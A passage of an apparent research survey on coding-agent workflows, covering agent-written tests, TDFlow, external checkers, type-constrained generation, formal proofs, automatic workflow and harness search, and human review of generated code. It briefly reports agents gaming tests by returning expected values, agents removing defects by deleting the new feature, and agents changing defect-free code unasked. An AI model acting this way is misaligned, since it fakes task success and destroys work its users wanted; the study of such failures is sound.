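To separate the effect of writing tests from the model's ability, the researchers changed the prompt. When asked to write new tests, GPT-5.2 did so in nearly every run and solved 359 of the 500 tasks, the same number as before, although it gained 27 tasks and lost 27 others. Gemini 3 Pro, given the same request, solved 5 fewer. When discouraged from writing new test files, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer tasks and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 9 fewer. Kimi also used about half as many input tokens. None of the differences in tasks solved is statistically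 significant, but the 95% interval for Kimi runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so a modest loss is possible.

The agents could still run the project's existing tests and try out commands, so this doesn't show that running code is useless. Many of the test files they wrote also weren't really tests. For every model that wrote enough of them to analyse, lines that print a value outnumbered lines that compare a value with the right answer. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 printing lines and 5 comparing lines per solved task. Printing a wrong value helps only if the model detects the error, for example that a refund of 20.00 should be 20.32.

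When agents do write down an expected answer, seeing their own faulty code can mislead them, as Konstantinou and colleagues found in the experiment described earlier. The description doesn't seem to help much once the model has seen the code. Tests based on both the code and the description found only 1.9 percentage points more faults than tests based on the code alone. Tests based only on the description found 13.2 points more than tests based on both.

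Line coverage, the usual measure of thoroughness, would not reveal the problem, because tests ran more than 95% of the lines whether they were written before or after the code. Tests written after the code also often used an input that triggered the fault but failed to expose it. Konstantinou and colleagues therefore suspect that the problem lies in the tests' expected answers. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) supports this. When models saw faulty code, 3.8% of their tests treated the faulty behaviour as correct and only 3.0% exposed it.

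Models wrote better tests from even a deliberately vague description alone than from a description and the code together, scoring 10.6 to 14.0 points higher on one set of exercises. These experiments used short exercises and mostly small models, so the size of the effect in a large project is unknown.

### What happens when the tests come first?

Test-driven development is an older practice in which programmers write the tests before the code. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a workflow for repairing projects. One agent reads the failing tests and the project, then proposes a change. The workflow applies the change and runs the tests. For each test that still fails, a separate agent steps through the code with a debugger, which can pause a program and show its data, and writes a report. The first agent uses these reports and its earlier attempts to propose a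 new change, for up to ten rounds. No agent may edit the tests.

The workflow solved 94.3% of SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 and the benchmark's own tests, but 68.0% with tests that a model had written from the problem report. The difference shows how much the workflow depends on good tests. The 94.3% isn't comparable with an ordinary pass rate, because the agents could see the tests used to grade their work.

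Han and colleagues also looked at the tasks for which all the generated tests were valid, meaning that they failed on the old code and passed on the developers' repair. The workflow solved 93.3% of these tasks. Han and colleagues conclude that it makes no difference who writes a valid test. That may be right, but tasks for which a model can write valid tests are probably also easier to solve.

The fixed structure seemed to help once the agents had a clear target. On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, TDFlow solved 88.8%, Agentless 61.0% and the freely exploring SWE-agent 49.0%. All three used GPT-4.1 and had access to the grading tests. TDFlow's figure covers only 278 of the 300 tasks because the rest would not run in it. On SWE-bench Verified, removing the debugging agents lowered TDFlow's success rate from 94.3% to 87.2%. These gains are much larger than those stronger models got from elaborate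 harnesses in the competition tasks described earlier, and GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so they may not carry over to stronger models.

Giving an agent the tests creates an incentive to pass them with a trick, such as returning the expected values directly. Three programmers read all 800 runs in which the agent had the tests and found 7 such cases, which the researchers counted as failures.

But writing good tests takes a person time. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes TiCoder, a system that reduces this work to answering questions. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every candidate. The user then sees a test and marks its result as right, wrong or undefined, and TiCoder drops the candidates that conflict with the answer.

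For the refund function, some candidates might return 20.00 for 10 July and others 20.32. TiCoder would prioritize a test on which they disagree, and someone in accounts could say which amount is right without reading any code. Lahiri reports a study in which 15 professional developers judged generated code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it. The study was small and used benchmark exercises. TiCoder can miss a misreading that all the candidates share, as can the comparison of two programs that Monperrus suggests.

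### Can an external checker guide the repair?

Some rules appear in neither the request nor the tests. For example, a project might forbid its data layer from using code that handles web pages, or require a test with every new command. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 violations and other defects in 25 pull requests to open-source projects. Agents then tried to repair them, either by reviewing the change themselves or by using findings from an external checker, which gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair. Each configuration ran five times per pull request.

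| Percentage of runs | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, agent alone | 26 | 46 | 45 |
| Repaired, with checker | 69 | 90 | 93 |
| Repaired, with checker but no deletion warning | 54 | 70 | 85 |
| Feature removed, agent alone | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Feature removed, with checker | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Feature removed, with checker but no deletion warning | 15 | 23 | 14 |

The checker helped mainly with rules that the agents couldn't infer from the code. Without it, they repaired almost every defect that was visible in the code, but succeeded in only 5 to 19 of the 45 runs that concerned the project's architecture. The middle-sized model with the checker succeeded in twice as many runs as the largest model without it, at about a fifth of the cost.

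The agents often removed a defect by deleting the new file that contained it, which also removed the feature. Fable did this in 44 of 125 runs when it worked alone. If the score had measured only whether the defect was gone, Fable would have received 80% instead of 45%. The checker normally warned agents when they had deleted a file, and deletions became common again without that warning.

An incomplete list of errors can also lead an agent to fix fewer of them. In one pull request, four calls to a function lacked an argument that the function now required, but the checker reported only one. Haiku fixed only that call in four of five runs, although it fixed all four in every run without the checker.

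On five additional pull requests with no defects, agents without the checker still changed code in most runs, and Fable deleted the feature in 5 of 25 runs. Agents with the checker, which reported nothing, left the code alone. But the instructions also differed. Agents without the checker were asked to review the change and fix any problems, while those with it were asked to fix the reported findings.

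Wynter's company sells the checker, which found all 31 defects that the study team had planted. Nine free tools without project-specific rules found 8. In ordinary work, somebody first has to define the rules, and a checker will miss some violations. The agents also had no compiler, which made their reviews weaker than usual. The results are better evidence that precise feedback helps than that the checker finds most faults.

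### What can a compiler rule out?

Unlike tests, some checks cover every possible run of a program. The most common is type checking. A type describes a kind of data, such as a number, a piece of text or a pair of numbers. Python's `monthrange(2026, 7)` returns the pair (2, 31), which gives the weekday on which July starts and the number of days in it. An agent that forgets this might write

```python
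unused = monthrange(year, month) - day
```

A type checker rejects the line without running it, because subtracting a number from a pair is invalid for any date. Compilers for languages such as TypeScript and Rust check types by default, but Python programmers need a separate tool.

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a case study of one company's code, gives some evidence that type checks help. After the company replaced a strong model with a weaker one that ran on its own computers, the share of commits that repaired something rose from 48.4% to 86.8% in Python but only from 41.7% to 63.3% in TypeScript. The study attributes the smaller rise to the TypeScript compiler exposing mistakes while the agent was still working. But the project used the two languages for different jobs, so the types may not account for the whole difference.

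*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check types while a model writes a program, whereas a compiler usually checks the finished program. A partial program is acceptable if it can be continued into one that passes the type checker. Each time the model proposes a token, the software keeps it if the resulting partial program is acceptable. Otherwise, the software sets the token's probability to zero and draws another. The finished program is therefore certain to pass the type check.

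The difficult part is deciding whether an unfinished program can still be completed. In one example, the code so far ended in `parseInt(num`, where `num` was a number but `parseInt` requires text. The model CodeLlama continued with `, 10)`, which the compiler would reject. The method searches for a chain of operations that leads from the current type to the required one, and finds that `.toString()` turns a number into text. It therefore rules out `, 10)` and allows `.toString()`.

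The researchers tested the method on TypeScript exercises with six open models. When the models wrote programs from a description, the method reduced the number that failed to compile by an average of 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. About 94% of the compile errors were type errors, so enforcing syntax rules alone would have prevented few of them. The method made generation about 40% to 50% slower.

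Correctness rose much less. With the constraint, Qwen2.5 32B, the most accurate model tested, went from solving 79.6% to 81.8% of HumanEval and from 76.3% to 76.6% of MBPP. Only 36 of its 1,020 programs had failed to compile without the constraint. The constraint made 21 of them compile, and 15 of those were correct. *Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025) notes that ruling out programs with type errors can simply move the model to another wrong program that has none. The refund function with its fixed 30, for example, passes every type check.

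All six models are old and fairly small, and an agent can now run the compiler and repair most type errors afterwards. *Generative Compilation* (2026) runs the compiler on the unfinished program, so the model receives the error message while it is still writing. This also works for rules that nobody has managed to enforce by restricting the model's choice of tokens, such as Rust's rules on which part of a program may use a piece of data at a given time.

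### How often can models prove their code correct?

Types usually describe what kind of value a function returns, but not which value. A formal specification can describe both. It typically has a precondition, which states what inputs the function must handle, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the result. A proof must show that the code satisfies the postcondition for every allowed input, and a small, trusted program accepts the proof only if each step is valid.

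Models write correct code much more often than they prove it correct. VeriContest, a benchmark from May 2026, contains 946 programming-competition problems in Rust, each with an expert-reviewed formal specification. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) gives the benchmark's results for GPT-5.5, which wrote a correct program from the description in 92.18% of cases. When given the specification and a correct program and asked only for the proof, it succeeded in 13.95% of cases (132 of 946).

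The model supplies the proof by adding notes to the code, which the checker can verify one by one. For a loop, it must find an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. Even a correct program doesn't include its invariants, and an invariant that is too weak or slightly wrong makes the whole proof fail. The 13.95% figure is a baseline from the benchmark's launch, and newer models and methods may do much better. *P³* (2026), for instance, has the model plan the program and its proof together, since a program can be easier or harder to prove correct depending on how it is written.

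Competition problems are also short and come with an exact description. *AutoSpec* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks don't systematically test agents on real programs translated mechanically from ordinary languages. Some use a language model to translate the program into the proof language, but the translation may differ from the original, and the proof would then be about the wrong program. *AutoSpec* instead translates Rust code with a fixed set of rules.

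### What if the proof uses the wrong specification?

Suppose a model turns the refund request into this specification, where *p* is the monthly price and *d* the day of cancellation (leaving rounding aside):

refund(*p*, *d*) = *p* × (30 − *d*) / 30, for every *p* and every *d* from 1 to 31.

The 30-day function does exactly this, so a proof of its correctness is easy to write and the checker accepts it. The proof covers every price and every day, which no set of tests could. But a customer who cancels on 10 July still gets 20.00 euros instead of 20.32. In the earlier notation, no program that satisfies this specification belongs to *U*, the set of programs that the company would accept, so a correct refund function would fail the check.

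A second requirement might reveal the mistake. If the specification also required that refunds never be negative, no program could meet both conditions, because the formula gives −1.00 for the 31st. But a model could resolve the conflict by setting the refund to zero on that day, and the proof would then succeed even though July refunds were still wrong.

A specification can also be true but too weak. "The refund is between zero and the monthly price" describes the correct function, but also one that always returns zero. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that a specification may be good enough to verify one program and still allow incorrect ones. In an example from *Spec-Harness* (2026), a model specified a function that swaps upper and lower case. OpenJML, a tool that verifies Java programs, accepted the specification even though it allowed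 any result for some inputs. OpenJML also accepted `ensures true`, a postcondition that every program meets.

One way to measure this weakness is to make small changes to the program and count how many altered versions the verifier rejects. The generated specification scored 0.36 on this measure, the empty one 0.09 and an exact one 0.94. The score ranks the three specifications correctly but doesn't show what to repair. It also can't detect the 30-day error, because the specification in that case matches the faulty function exactly, so the verifier would reject nearly every change to the function.

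Comparing the specification with the request is harder. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested whether generated specifications could be used to judge if code meets a requirement written in ordinary language. On 557 samples, the best version had an average balanced accuracy of 0.27, where guessing would score 0.5. A method that asked models to reason about the code without a formal specification scored 0.79. The formal method did badly mainly because it rejected many correct programs. Some specifications contained syntax errors or were impossible to verify, but many didn't express the requirement.

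*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) proposes a check that needs no human reviewer. A model translates the request independently into two formal languages, and the software accepts the specification only if a solver proves that the two versions are equivalent. This should catch a faulty translation, because the model may be less likely to make the same mistake in two different languages. But it can miss an omission in the request itself. For example, if the request doesn't say how long the month is, both versions may assume 30 days and pass the check.

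Worked examples can catch this error. VeriContest grades a generated specification by checking that it accepts correct cases and rejects altered ones. For the refund, the specification must accept the pair (10 July, 20.32) and reject the pair (10 July, 20.00), but the 30-day specification does the opposite. Someone who knows the company's terms can supply those two cases in a minute, even if they can't read the specification or the proof.

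## Can useful workflows be generated automatically?

In the experiments so far, people decided which stages a workflow should have, and some of those stages made the code worse. A program can instead choose the stages by trial and error, so nobody has to know in advance whether a second reviewer or a requirements document will help. If the workflow is written as code, a language model can propose a change to it, and software can run the new version on sample tasks and keep it if the score rises.

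### How AFlow searches for a workflow

The best-known system of this kind is *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024). A workflow in AFlow is a Python program that calls a language model. AFlow searches for workflows by varying the prompts for these calls and the code that connects them, while keeping the model and its settings fixed. It can also use ready-made parts called operators, such as "Ensemble", which combines several answers into one, and "Test", which checks a program by running it.

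AFlow searches for the workflow *W* that maximises *G*(*W*, *T*), the workflow's score on a type of task *T*. There are too many possible workflows to try them all, so AFlow uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which divides the search between improving the best candidates and exploring others. Each point in the tree is a complete workflow, and each branch leads to a modified version of it.

AFlow first sets aside 20% of the benchmark's tasks for the search and keeps the other 80% for the final test. It runs a blank workflow, a single call with no special instructions, five times on the search tasks and keeps the tasks whose scores vary most. Tasks that the model always or never solves would reveal little about whether a change helped. The search then repeats four steps for up to 20 rounds:

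1. *Selection.* AFlow picks a workflow to modify from the best ones so far and the blank one.
2. *Expansion.* A model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the experiments) sees the chosen workflow, earlier changes to it and whether they helped, and a log of its answers beside the expected ones. It then makes one change, such as adding an operator or rewriting a prompt.
3. *Evaluation.* AFlow runs the new workflow five times on the search tasks and averages the scores.
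4. *Feedback.* It records the change and its effect with the parent workflow, so that later rounds can build on successes and avoid repeating failures.

The chance of selecting workflow *i* out of *n* candidates is

λ/*n* + (1 − λ) × exp(α(*s*ᵢ − *s*ₘₐₓ)) / Σⱼ exp(α(*s*ⱼ − *s*ₘₐₓ)),

where *s*ᵢ is its score, *s*ₘₐₓ is the best score, λ = 0.2 and α = 0.4. Suppose three workflows score 80, 78 and 70 points. AFlow then picks them with probabilities of about 61%, 31% and 8%. The first term gives even a poor workflow some chance, which helps the search avoid getting stuck on small variations of one idea.

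Many of the workflow changes tried in automatic searches fail. In a search on school mathematics problems, one round added a review step that changed answers without solving the problem again, and accuracy fell. Another round added a step that rephrased each problem first, but the new prompt overemphasized discounts.

### What did AFlow find for coding?

On MBPP, the set of short Python exercises, the search arrived at a workflow in which a model writes tests and the workflow runs them. Zhang and colleagues compare it to AlphaCodium, a coding workflow that people had designed by hand. A much simplified workflow of this type might look like this:

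```python
def workflow(task):
    code = generate(task)
    tests = write_tests(task)
    result = run(code, tests)
    if result.failed:
        code = revise(task, code, result.errors)
    return code
```

This fits the experiments on hand-designed teams, where testing and repair contributed most. But people had supplied "Test" as an operator, so the search didn't have to invent it. When AFlow searched for a mathematics workflow without any operators, it built its own version of "Ensemble" and scored 93.1%, only slightly more than the 92.7% from a direct request.

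With GPT-4o mini, the generated workflows raised the pass rate from 87.0% to 94.7% on HumanEval and from 71.8% to 83.4% on MBPP. They also beat six hand-designed methods, the best of which scored 91.6% and 73.6%. But those were general prompting methods, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or staging a debate between several personas, and none of them runs the code. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the advantage came from automatic design and how much from running programs. It also left out AlphaCodium.

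The measured gain also varies between papers. Two later papers tested AFlow with the same model, GPT-4o mini: *SEW*, by Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), and *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, in which Xu and colleagues proved that one conversation can reproduce a team of agents. The table gives the pass rates as percentages.

| Measured by | HumanEval, direct request | HumanEval, AFlow | MBPP, direct request | MBPP, AFlow |
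|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 87.0 | 94.7 | 71.8 | 83.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | 80.2 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 83.9 |
| Xu and colleagues | 89.1 | 90.1 | 72.6 | 78.8 |

AFlow helped in every case, but its gain on HumanEval ranged from 1.0 to 11.4 percentage points. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the final test uses about 131 of them, so one problem changes the score by about 0.8 points. Stronger models also have little room to improve. With GPT-4o, the workflow raised the score from 93.9% to 96.2%, or about three problems.

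### How do ADAS, SEW and A²Flow differ?

ADAS, a slightly earlier system from 2024, also represents workflows as code and has a model rewrite them, but it keeps past attempts in one long list instead of a tree. Zhang and colleagues argue that the growing list makes it hard for the model to learn from earlier results. In their comparison, ADAS scored 82.4% on HumanEval and 53.4% on MBPP, worse than a direct request. Liu and colleagues found that ADAS beat a direct request on both, so the low scores may partly reflect how Zhang and colleagues ran it.

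In SEW, a model writes a workflow from a description of the benchmark instead of assembling one from operators. The model then follows a "mutation prompt" to change the workflow's structure, and a further step rewrites each agent's instructions. Sometimes the model rewrites the mutation prompt before applying it.

Liu and colleagues report the following pass rates for Claude Opus 4.6. LiveCodeBench is a set of harder programming problems, and they used 300 of them for testing. In the first workflow, one agent summarises the task and another writes the code. In the second, a reviewer judges the code and another agent rewrites it if necessary.

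| Version | HumanEval+ | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 91.5 | 85.3 | 52.0 |
| Summarise, then code | 93.2 | 88.8 | 55.0 |
| The same, with rewritten instructions | 94.6 | 93.0 | 60.2 |
| Code, review and rewrite | 94.0 | 87.2 | 54.0 |
| The same, with rewritten instructions | 95.2 | 91.0 | 58.5 |

The largest gain on LiveCodeBench is 8.2 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 16 if the two results were independent. For both workflows, rewriting the instructions helped more than changing the structure did on MBPP and LiveCodeBench, but less on HumanEval+. The workflows used 57% and 92% more tokens on LiveCodeBench than direct requests. Liu and colleagues did not test whether Opus would gain as much from using those tokens for extra attempts.

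The paper is also not entirely clear about which models produced these figures. The text says the main comparison used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, but the table it refers to lists GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the paper gives no separate scores for GPT-5.3. The results are therefore weak evidence about current models.

In *A²Flow*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2025) try to remove AFlow's dependence on hand-made operators. A model breaks example tasks into steps, merges similar steps, and refines them into a few general operators. AFlow's tree search then builds workflows from these operators. Each operator can also use the results of all earlier steps, whereas in AFlow it can use only the result of the previous one.

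With GPT-4o mini, A²Flow scored 85.0% on MBPP, compared with 83.4% for AFlow. On HumanEval it scored 92.4%, above the 90.9% that Zhao and colleagues list for AFlow but below the 94.7% in AFlow's own paper. In the only ablation, which used mathematics problems, the generated operators scored 53.9% without the shared memory, AFlow's hand-made operators scored 56.2%, and the complete system scored 58.5%. Generating operators automatically may save people work, but there is little sign that the generated operators are better than hand-made ones.

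### Can a search find cheaper workflows?

A search that rewards only correct answers tends to add calls to the model. Xu and colleagues' system, OneFlow, also accounts for cost by maximising α*P* − β*C*, where *P* is performance, *C* is the cost of running the workflow, and α and β set their relative importance. One model proposes improvements and a second revises them to reduce their cost. The resulting workflows have fewer agents, with longer instructions for each.

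The table compares OneFlow with AFlow on GPT-4o mini. The costs cover each benchmark's whole test set and leave out the search.

| Workflow | HumanEval (%) | Cost | MBPP (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow, separate agents | 90.1 | $0.198 | 78.8 | $0.393 |
| OneFlow, separate agents | 91.6 | $0.026 | 81.1 | $0.070 |
| OneFlow, one conversation | 92.1 | $0.020 | 81.4 | $0.063 |

One conversation did at least as well as separate agents, as the proof would suggest, and cost less. But most of the saving came from the simpler workflow. On HumanEval, switching from AFlow to OneFlow cut the cost by 87%, and putting OneFlow's agents into one conversation saved less than a cent more. The costs for one conversation are estimates, because Xu and colleagues simulated the savings from reusing text that the model had already processed.

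They repeated parts of the experiment with two other small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen-3 8B. A workflow that combined GPT-4o mini and Haiku scored 87.0% on HumanEval, while AFlow's workflows for each model alone scored 90.1% and 90.8%. This was a pilot with one generated workflow, so it doesn't show that mixing models is a bad idea in general.

Finding a workflow automatically is expensive, even if the finished workflow is cheap to run. On HumanEval, AFlow's search could take 3,300 workflow runs (20 rounds, with five runs on each of up to 33 tasks), about 25 times the number of problems in the final test. A company would recover the cost of the search only if it used the workflow on many similar tasks.

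### Can agents improve a whole harness?

In 2026, researchers extended the search from small workflows to entire harnesses, including their tools and memory. They had some reason to expect large gains, because in a comparison cited by *Doc2Harness* (2026), the choice of harness changed scores by 27.4 points, almost as much as the choice of model (29.4 points).

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a harness whose only tool was a command line. Three agents, all running on GPT-5.4, then worked in a loop. The first attempted the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark. The second read the transcripts and reported why attempts had failed. The third edited the harness and predicted which tasks each edit would fix or break. In the next round, the system compared these predictions with the results and reversed edits that hadn't worked. The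 editing agent could not change the model, its reasoning budget or the grader.

After ten rounds and about 32 hours, the success rate had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%. OpenAI's Codex harness scored 71.9% with the same tasks. (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, give 71.9% as the evolved harness's score on SWE-bench Verified, but this appears to be a mix-up with the Codex result.)

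For the ablation, Lin and colleagues added one evolved part at a time to the original harness.

| Harness | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 69.7 |
| With evolved memory | 75.3 |
| With evolved tools | 73.0 |
| With evolved middleware | 71.9 |
| With evolved system prompt | 67.4 |
| All evolved parts | 77.0 |

The memory contained 12 lessons from earlier failures. The main tool was a 1,364-line replacement for the command line that also showed hints from nearby files. The middleware, which is code that runs between the model's steps, made the agent check its work before finishing, so the loop had produced a gate similar to one a person might have designed.

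The system prompt contained 79 lines of general advice and lowered the score. Lin and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from the parts that change what the agent can do or remember, not from written strategy. That is plausible, but one task is worth 1.1 points, so the drop amounts to only two tasks. The parts also overlapped, since their separate gains add up to 11.1 points but the complete harness gained 7.3. On the 30 hardest tasks, memory alone scored 63.3% and the complete harness 53.3%, perhaps because several parts made the agent repeat the same checks until it ran short of time.

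The editing agent predicted about half of the tasks that the next version would newly solve, but only 11% of the tasks that version would newly fail. An edit with a convincing explanation can therefore still break something else. This problem is also common when agents change ordinary software.

### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

Lin and colleagues measured the 77.0% on the same 89 tasks they had used to improve the harness, and they kept the best version, so some of the gain may come from fitting those tasks. The evolved harness also raised the scores of three models from other companies by 5.1 to 10.1 points, but on the same tasks. The evolved harness solved 75.6% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which the loop had never used, and the original harness solved 75.2%, a difference of two tasks. The evolved harness did use 12% fewer tokens.

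Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested the method on tasks that had not been used to develop the harness. They divided a corrected version of Terminal-Bench into 45 tasks for improving the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. On those 34 tasks, the average success rate of three models was 63.2% both before and after the method changed the harness.

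They also compared evolving the harness with using the same budget for more attempts. When the agents had no tests to check their work, one attempt with the original harness solved 68.2% of all 89 tasks. Making five attempts and letting the model choose the best raised this to 72.3%, while evolving the harness lowered it to 67.4%. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. When the grading tests were available, at least one of five independent attempts succeeded on 82.0% of the tasks, compared with 79.0% for the attempts made during evolution.

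In the test on separate tasks, the improvement from the better harness did not carry over. If it had, there would be a strong argument that this comparison undervalues the harness, because a company pays for a better harness once but pays for extra attempts on every new task. Still, 34 tasks are too few to rule out a modest gain. Wang and colleagues also allowed five rounds instead of ten and turned off an agent that Lin and colleagues had used to collect ideas from existing coding agents.

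There may also have been little left to improve. Wang and colleagues suggest that a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks that these models can solve. Barbaste and colleagues note that the results reported for Mini-SWE-Agent, which has about 100 lines of code, are in the same range on SWE-bench Verified as those for far larger harnesses.

Evolution did much better on unfamiliar computer games, where the agent got frequent feedback and could adapt its harness to each game. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, which require a player to work out the rules, the average score of Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 43.3 to 77.5. The agent wrote tools for itself, such as one that compares successive images. A programming project with unusual tools and fast, reliable tests might give an agent similar opportunities to adapt its harness, but these studies didn't include one.

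### Can a separate test set still be misleading?

Testing a harness on new tasks from the same benchmark can reveal that it has memorised the old ones, but not that it relies on a feature shared by the whole benchmark. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) reports an example from a set of questions about US Treasury documents. When a document states a unit such as "millions", a table starts on the next line in 95.2% of cases, so a harness can learn to look for units just above a table. This rule also works on new questions from the benchmark, but may fail on documents with a different layout.

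Something similar could happen if a company evolved a harness on its own bug reports. If the report template always lists the faulty file first, the harness might learn to open only the first file listed. It would pass a test on unseen reports that use the same template, but fail when someone changed the template.

Zhu and colleagues propose a method called CHASE, which changes the presentation of the tasks while the harness is evolving. One agent improves the harness. Another looks for a change in presentation, such as a different order of fields in a tool's output, that removes as much of the improvement as possible. Automatic checks confirm that the tasks and answers are still the same. Let *G* be the evolved harness's gain over the original one under the usual presentation, and *G*ᵦ its gain under the changed presentation *b*. The loss is

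Δᵦ = *G* − *G*ᵦ.

If fresh tasks confirm the loss, the change goes into an archive. Later versions of the harness must keep Δᵦ below a set limit for every archived change. The comparison uses gains instead of raw scores because a new presentation can make the tasks harder for both harnesses.

Zhu and colleagues tested the final harnesses on 21 of the hardest tasks in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. HarnessEvolve, an existing method that already checks its edits on separate tasks, had gained 8.57 points. When the bug reports and tool outputs had a different format, its gain fell to 3.81 points, while CHASE's fell from 11.43 to 10.48. However, HarnessEvolve's loss of 4.76 points is equivalent to only one of the 21 tasks. The results were clearer on an artificial benchmark with known shortcuts. After they removed the shortcuts, CHASE scored 38.30% and HarnessEvolve scored 18.27%.

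CHASE can protect only against changes that its second agent tries. It doesn't change the answers or the scoring, so it can't correct a bad test. If the scoring tasks check the refund function only in June, a workflow that produces the 30-day version gets a full score, and adding a step that looks up the company's terms wouldn't raise it.

### Is a generated workflow easier to check?

A workflow written as code has some of the advantages of a hand-designed one. A developer can read it and see that the tests run before the program finishes. The developer also needs to review it only once, however many programs it helps to write. But an error in the workflow can affect all those programs, and a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that its parts make sense.

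SEW's appendix, for example, prints the rewritten instructions for a workflow that first summarises a task and then codes it. The summarising agent was originally instructed to summarise the programming task. Its new instructions are to write a science fiction story about a floating city above a dying Earth, and the programming task is attached at the end. The coding agent's instructions include an essay on creative thinking and a program that squares numbers. Liu and colleagues report that this version scored 60.2% on LiveCodeBench, while the version with sensible instructions scored 55.0%. A reviewer could not work out from the instructions why this version worked or when it would stop working.

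Generated workflows can also fail in more ordinary ways. When SEW wrote its workflows in Python, 91% were valid but only 50% produced runnable code. One workflow ended with the reviewer, so it output a review instead of a program. Such faults are easy to find by running the workflow on a few tasks.

Some systems make the search itself easier to check. Lin and colleagues' system stores every edit separately, with the failure that prompted it and the predicted effect, so a developer can trace a strange rule to its origin and remove it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* by turning recurring decisions into ordinary code. Their system begins with almost no strategy and collects several failed tasks. A model may then edit only the functions that ran in those failures, though it can also add a few new ones. The system restores the old version unless the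 new one fixes enough of the failures without lowering the success rate on a separate set of tasks. The final score comes from a third set of tasks.

The resulting harnesses made 76.0% to 91.8% fewer model calls than an ordinary agent that chose each step itself. Undoing harmful edits and limiting edits to the functions involved both improved the final success rate. The tasks were web research and using websites, so it is unclear how well the method would work for programming. But fixed code for deciding when to retry or stop is easier to test than a prompt.

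Even then, someone has to check the workflow as well as the programs it produces, and check it again when the model changes. The workflow AFlow found for DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 94.7% on HumanEval with that model but only 90.8% with GPT-4o mini. A separate search for GPT-4o mini had found a workflow that scored 94.7% with it.

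## Do structured workflows make code easier for people to check?

A workflow can be useful even if it doesn't reduce the number of errors in the code, as long as it helps people find more of them. Suppose a model writes 100 changes for each of two teams, and 20 of each team's changes are wrong. If the first team's reviewers find 8 of these and the second team's find 14, the first team ships 12 faulty changes and the second ships 6.

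Researchers could test a workflow for this effect by planting errors in generated code, then giving some reviewers only the code and others the workflow's documents as well. They would record the errors each group found, the correct code it rejected and the time it took. They could also ask reviewers to trace each requirement to the code. For the refund specification, a reviewer would have to point to the line that credits the customer's account and to a test that fails if the money goes to the card.

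Time matters because documents take time to read. Suppose reviewers find a share *q*₀ of the errors when they spend *c* minutes on the code alone, and a share *q*₁ when they spend another *d* minutes on the documents. With a long queue of similar changes, the documents help them find more errors per minute only if

*q*₁/*q*₀ > 1 + *d*/*c*.

Suppose reviewers find 40% of the errors when they spend 20 minutes reading the code alone. If reading the documents as well takes another 10 minutes, they would have to find more than 60% of the errors for the documents to increase the share they find per minute.

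### How well do people check generated code?

Few controlled experiments have tested this with people, and they cover tests and explanations better than specifications.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people, mostly intermediate Python programmers, write short functions with a coding agent. Everyone had a written list of requirements and a set of automatic checks, and knew that the checks covered only basic behaviour. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the checks but broke a requirement. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

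In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the faulty version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The table shows how well participants did with checks of this kind.

| Step reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
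| Checked a risk related to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check. Most of the unfixed defects were missed early, when people reran an example or asked the agent to check its code without saying what to look for. A workflow that linked a test to each requirement might help. But every participant had the list of requirements, so the experiment can't show how much the list itself helped. The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so 39% isn't a general rate.

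Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. One incorrect assertion, about the elements that two lists have in common, wrongly kept duplicates, and only 10% of the people who saw it noticed the mistake.

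Some of the assertions came with a plain-language explanation. Accurate explanations added about 20 seconds to each judgement and did not significantly improve accuracy. Explanations that left out a condition made people less accurate than complete explanations did, and more confident than no explanation did.

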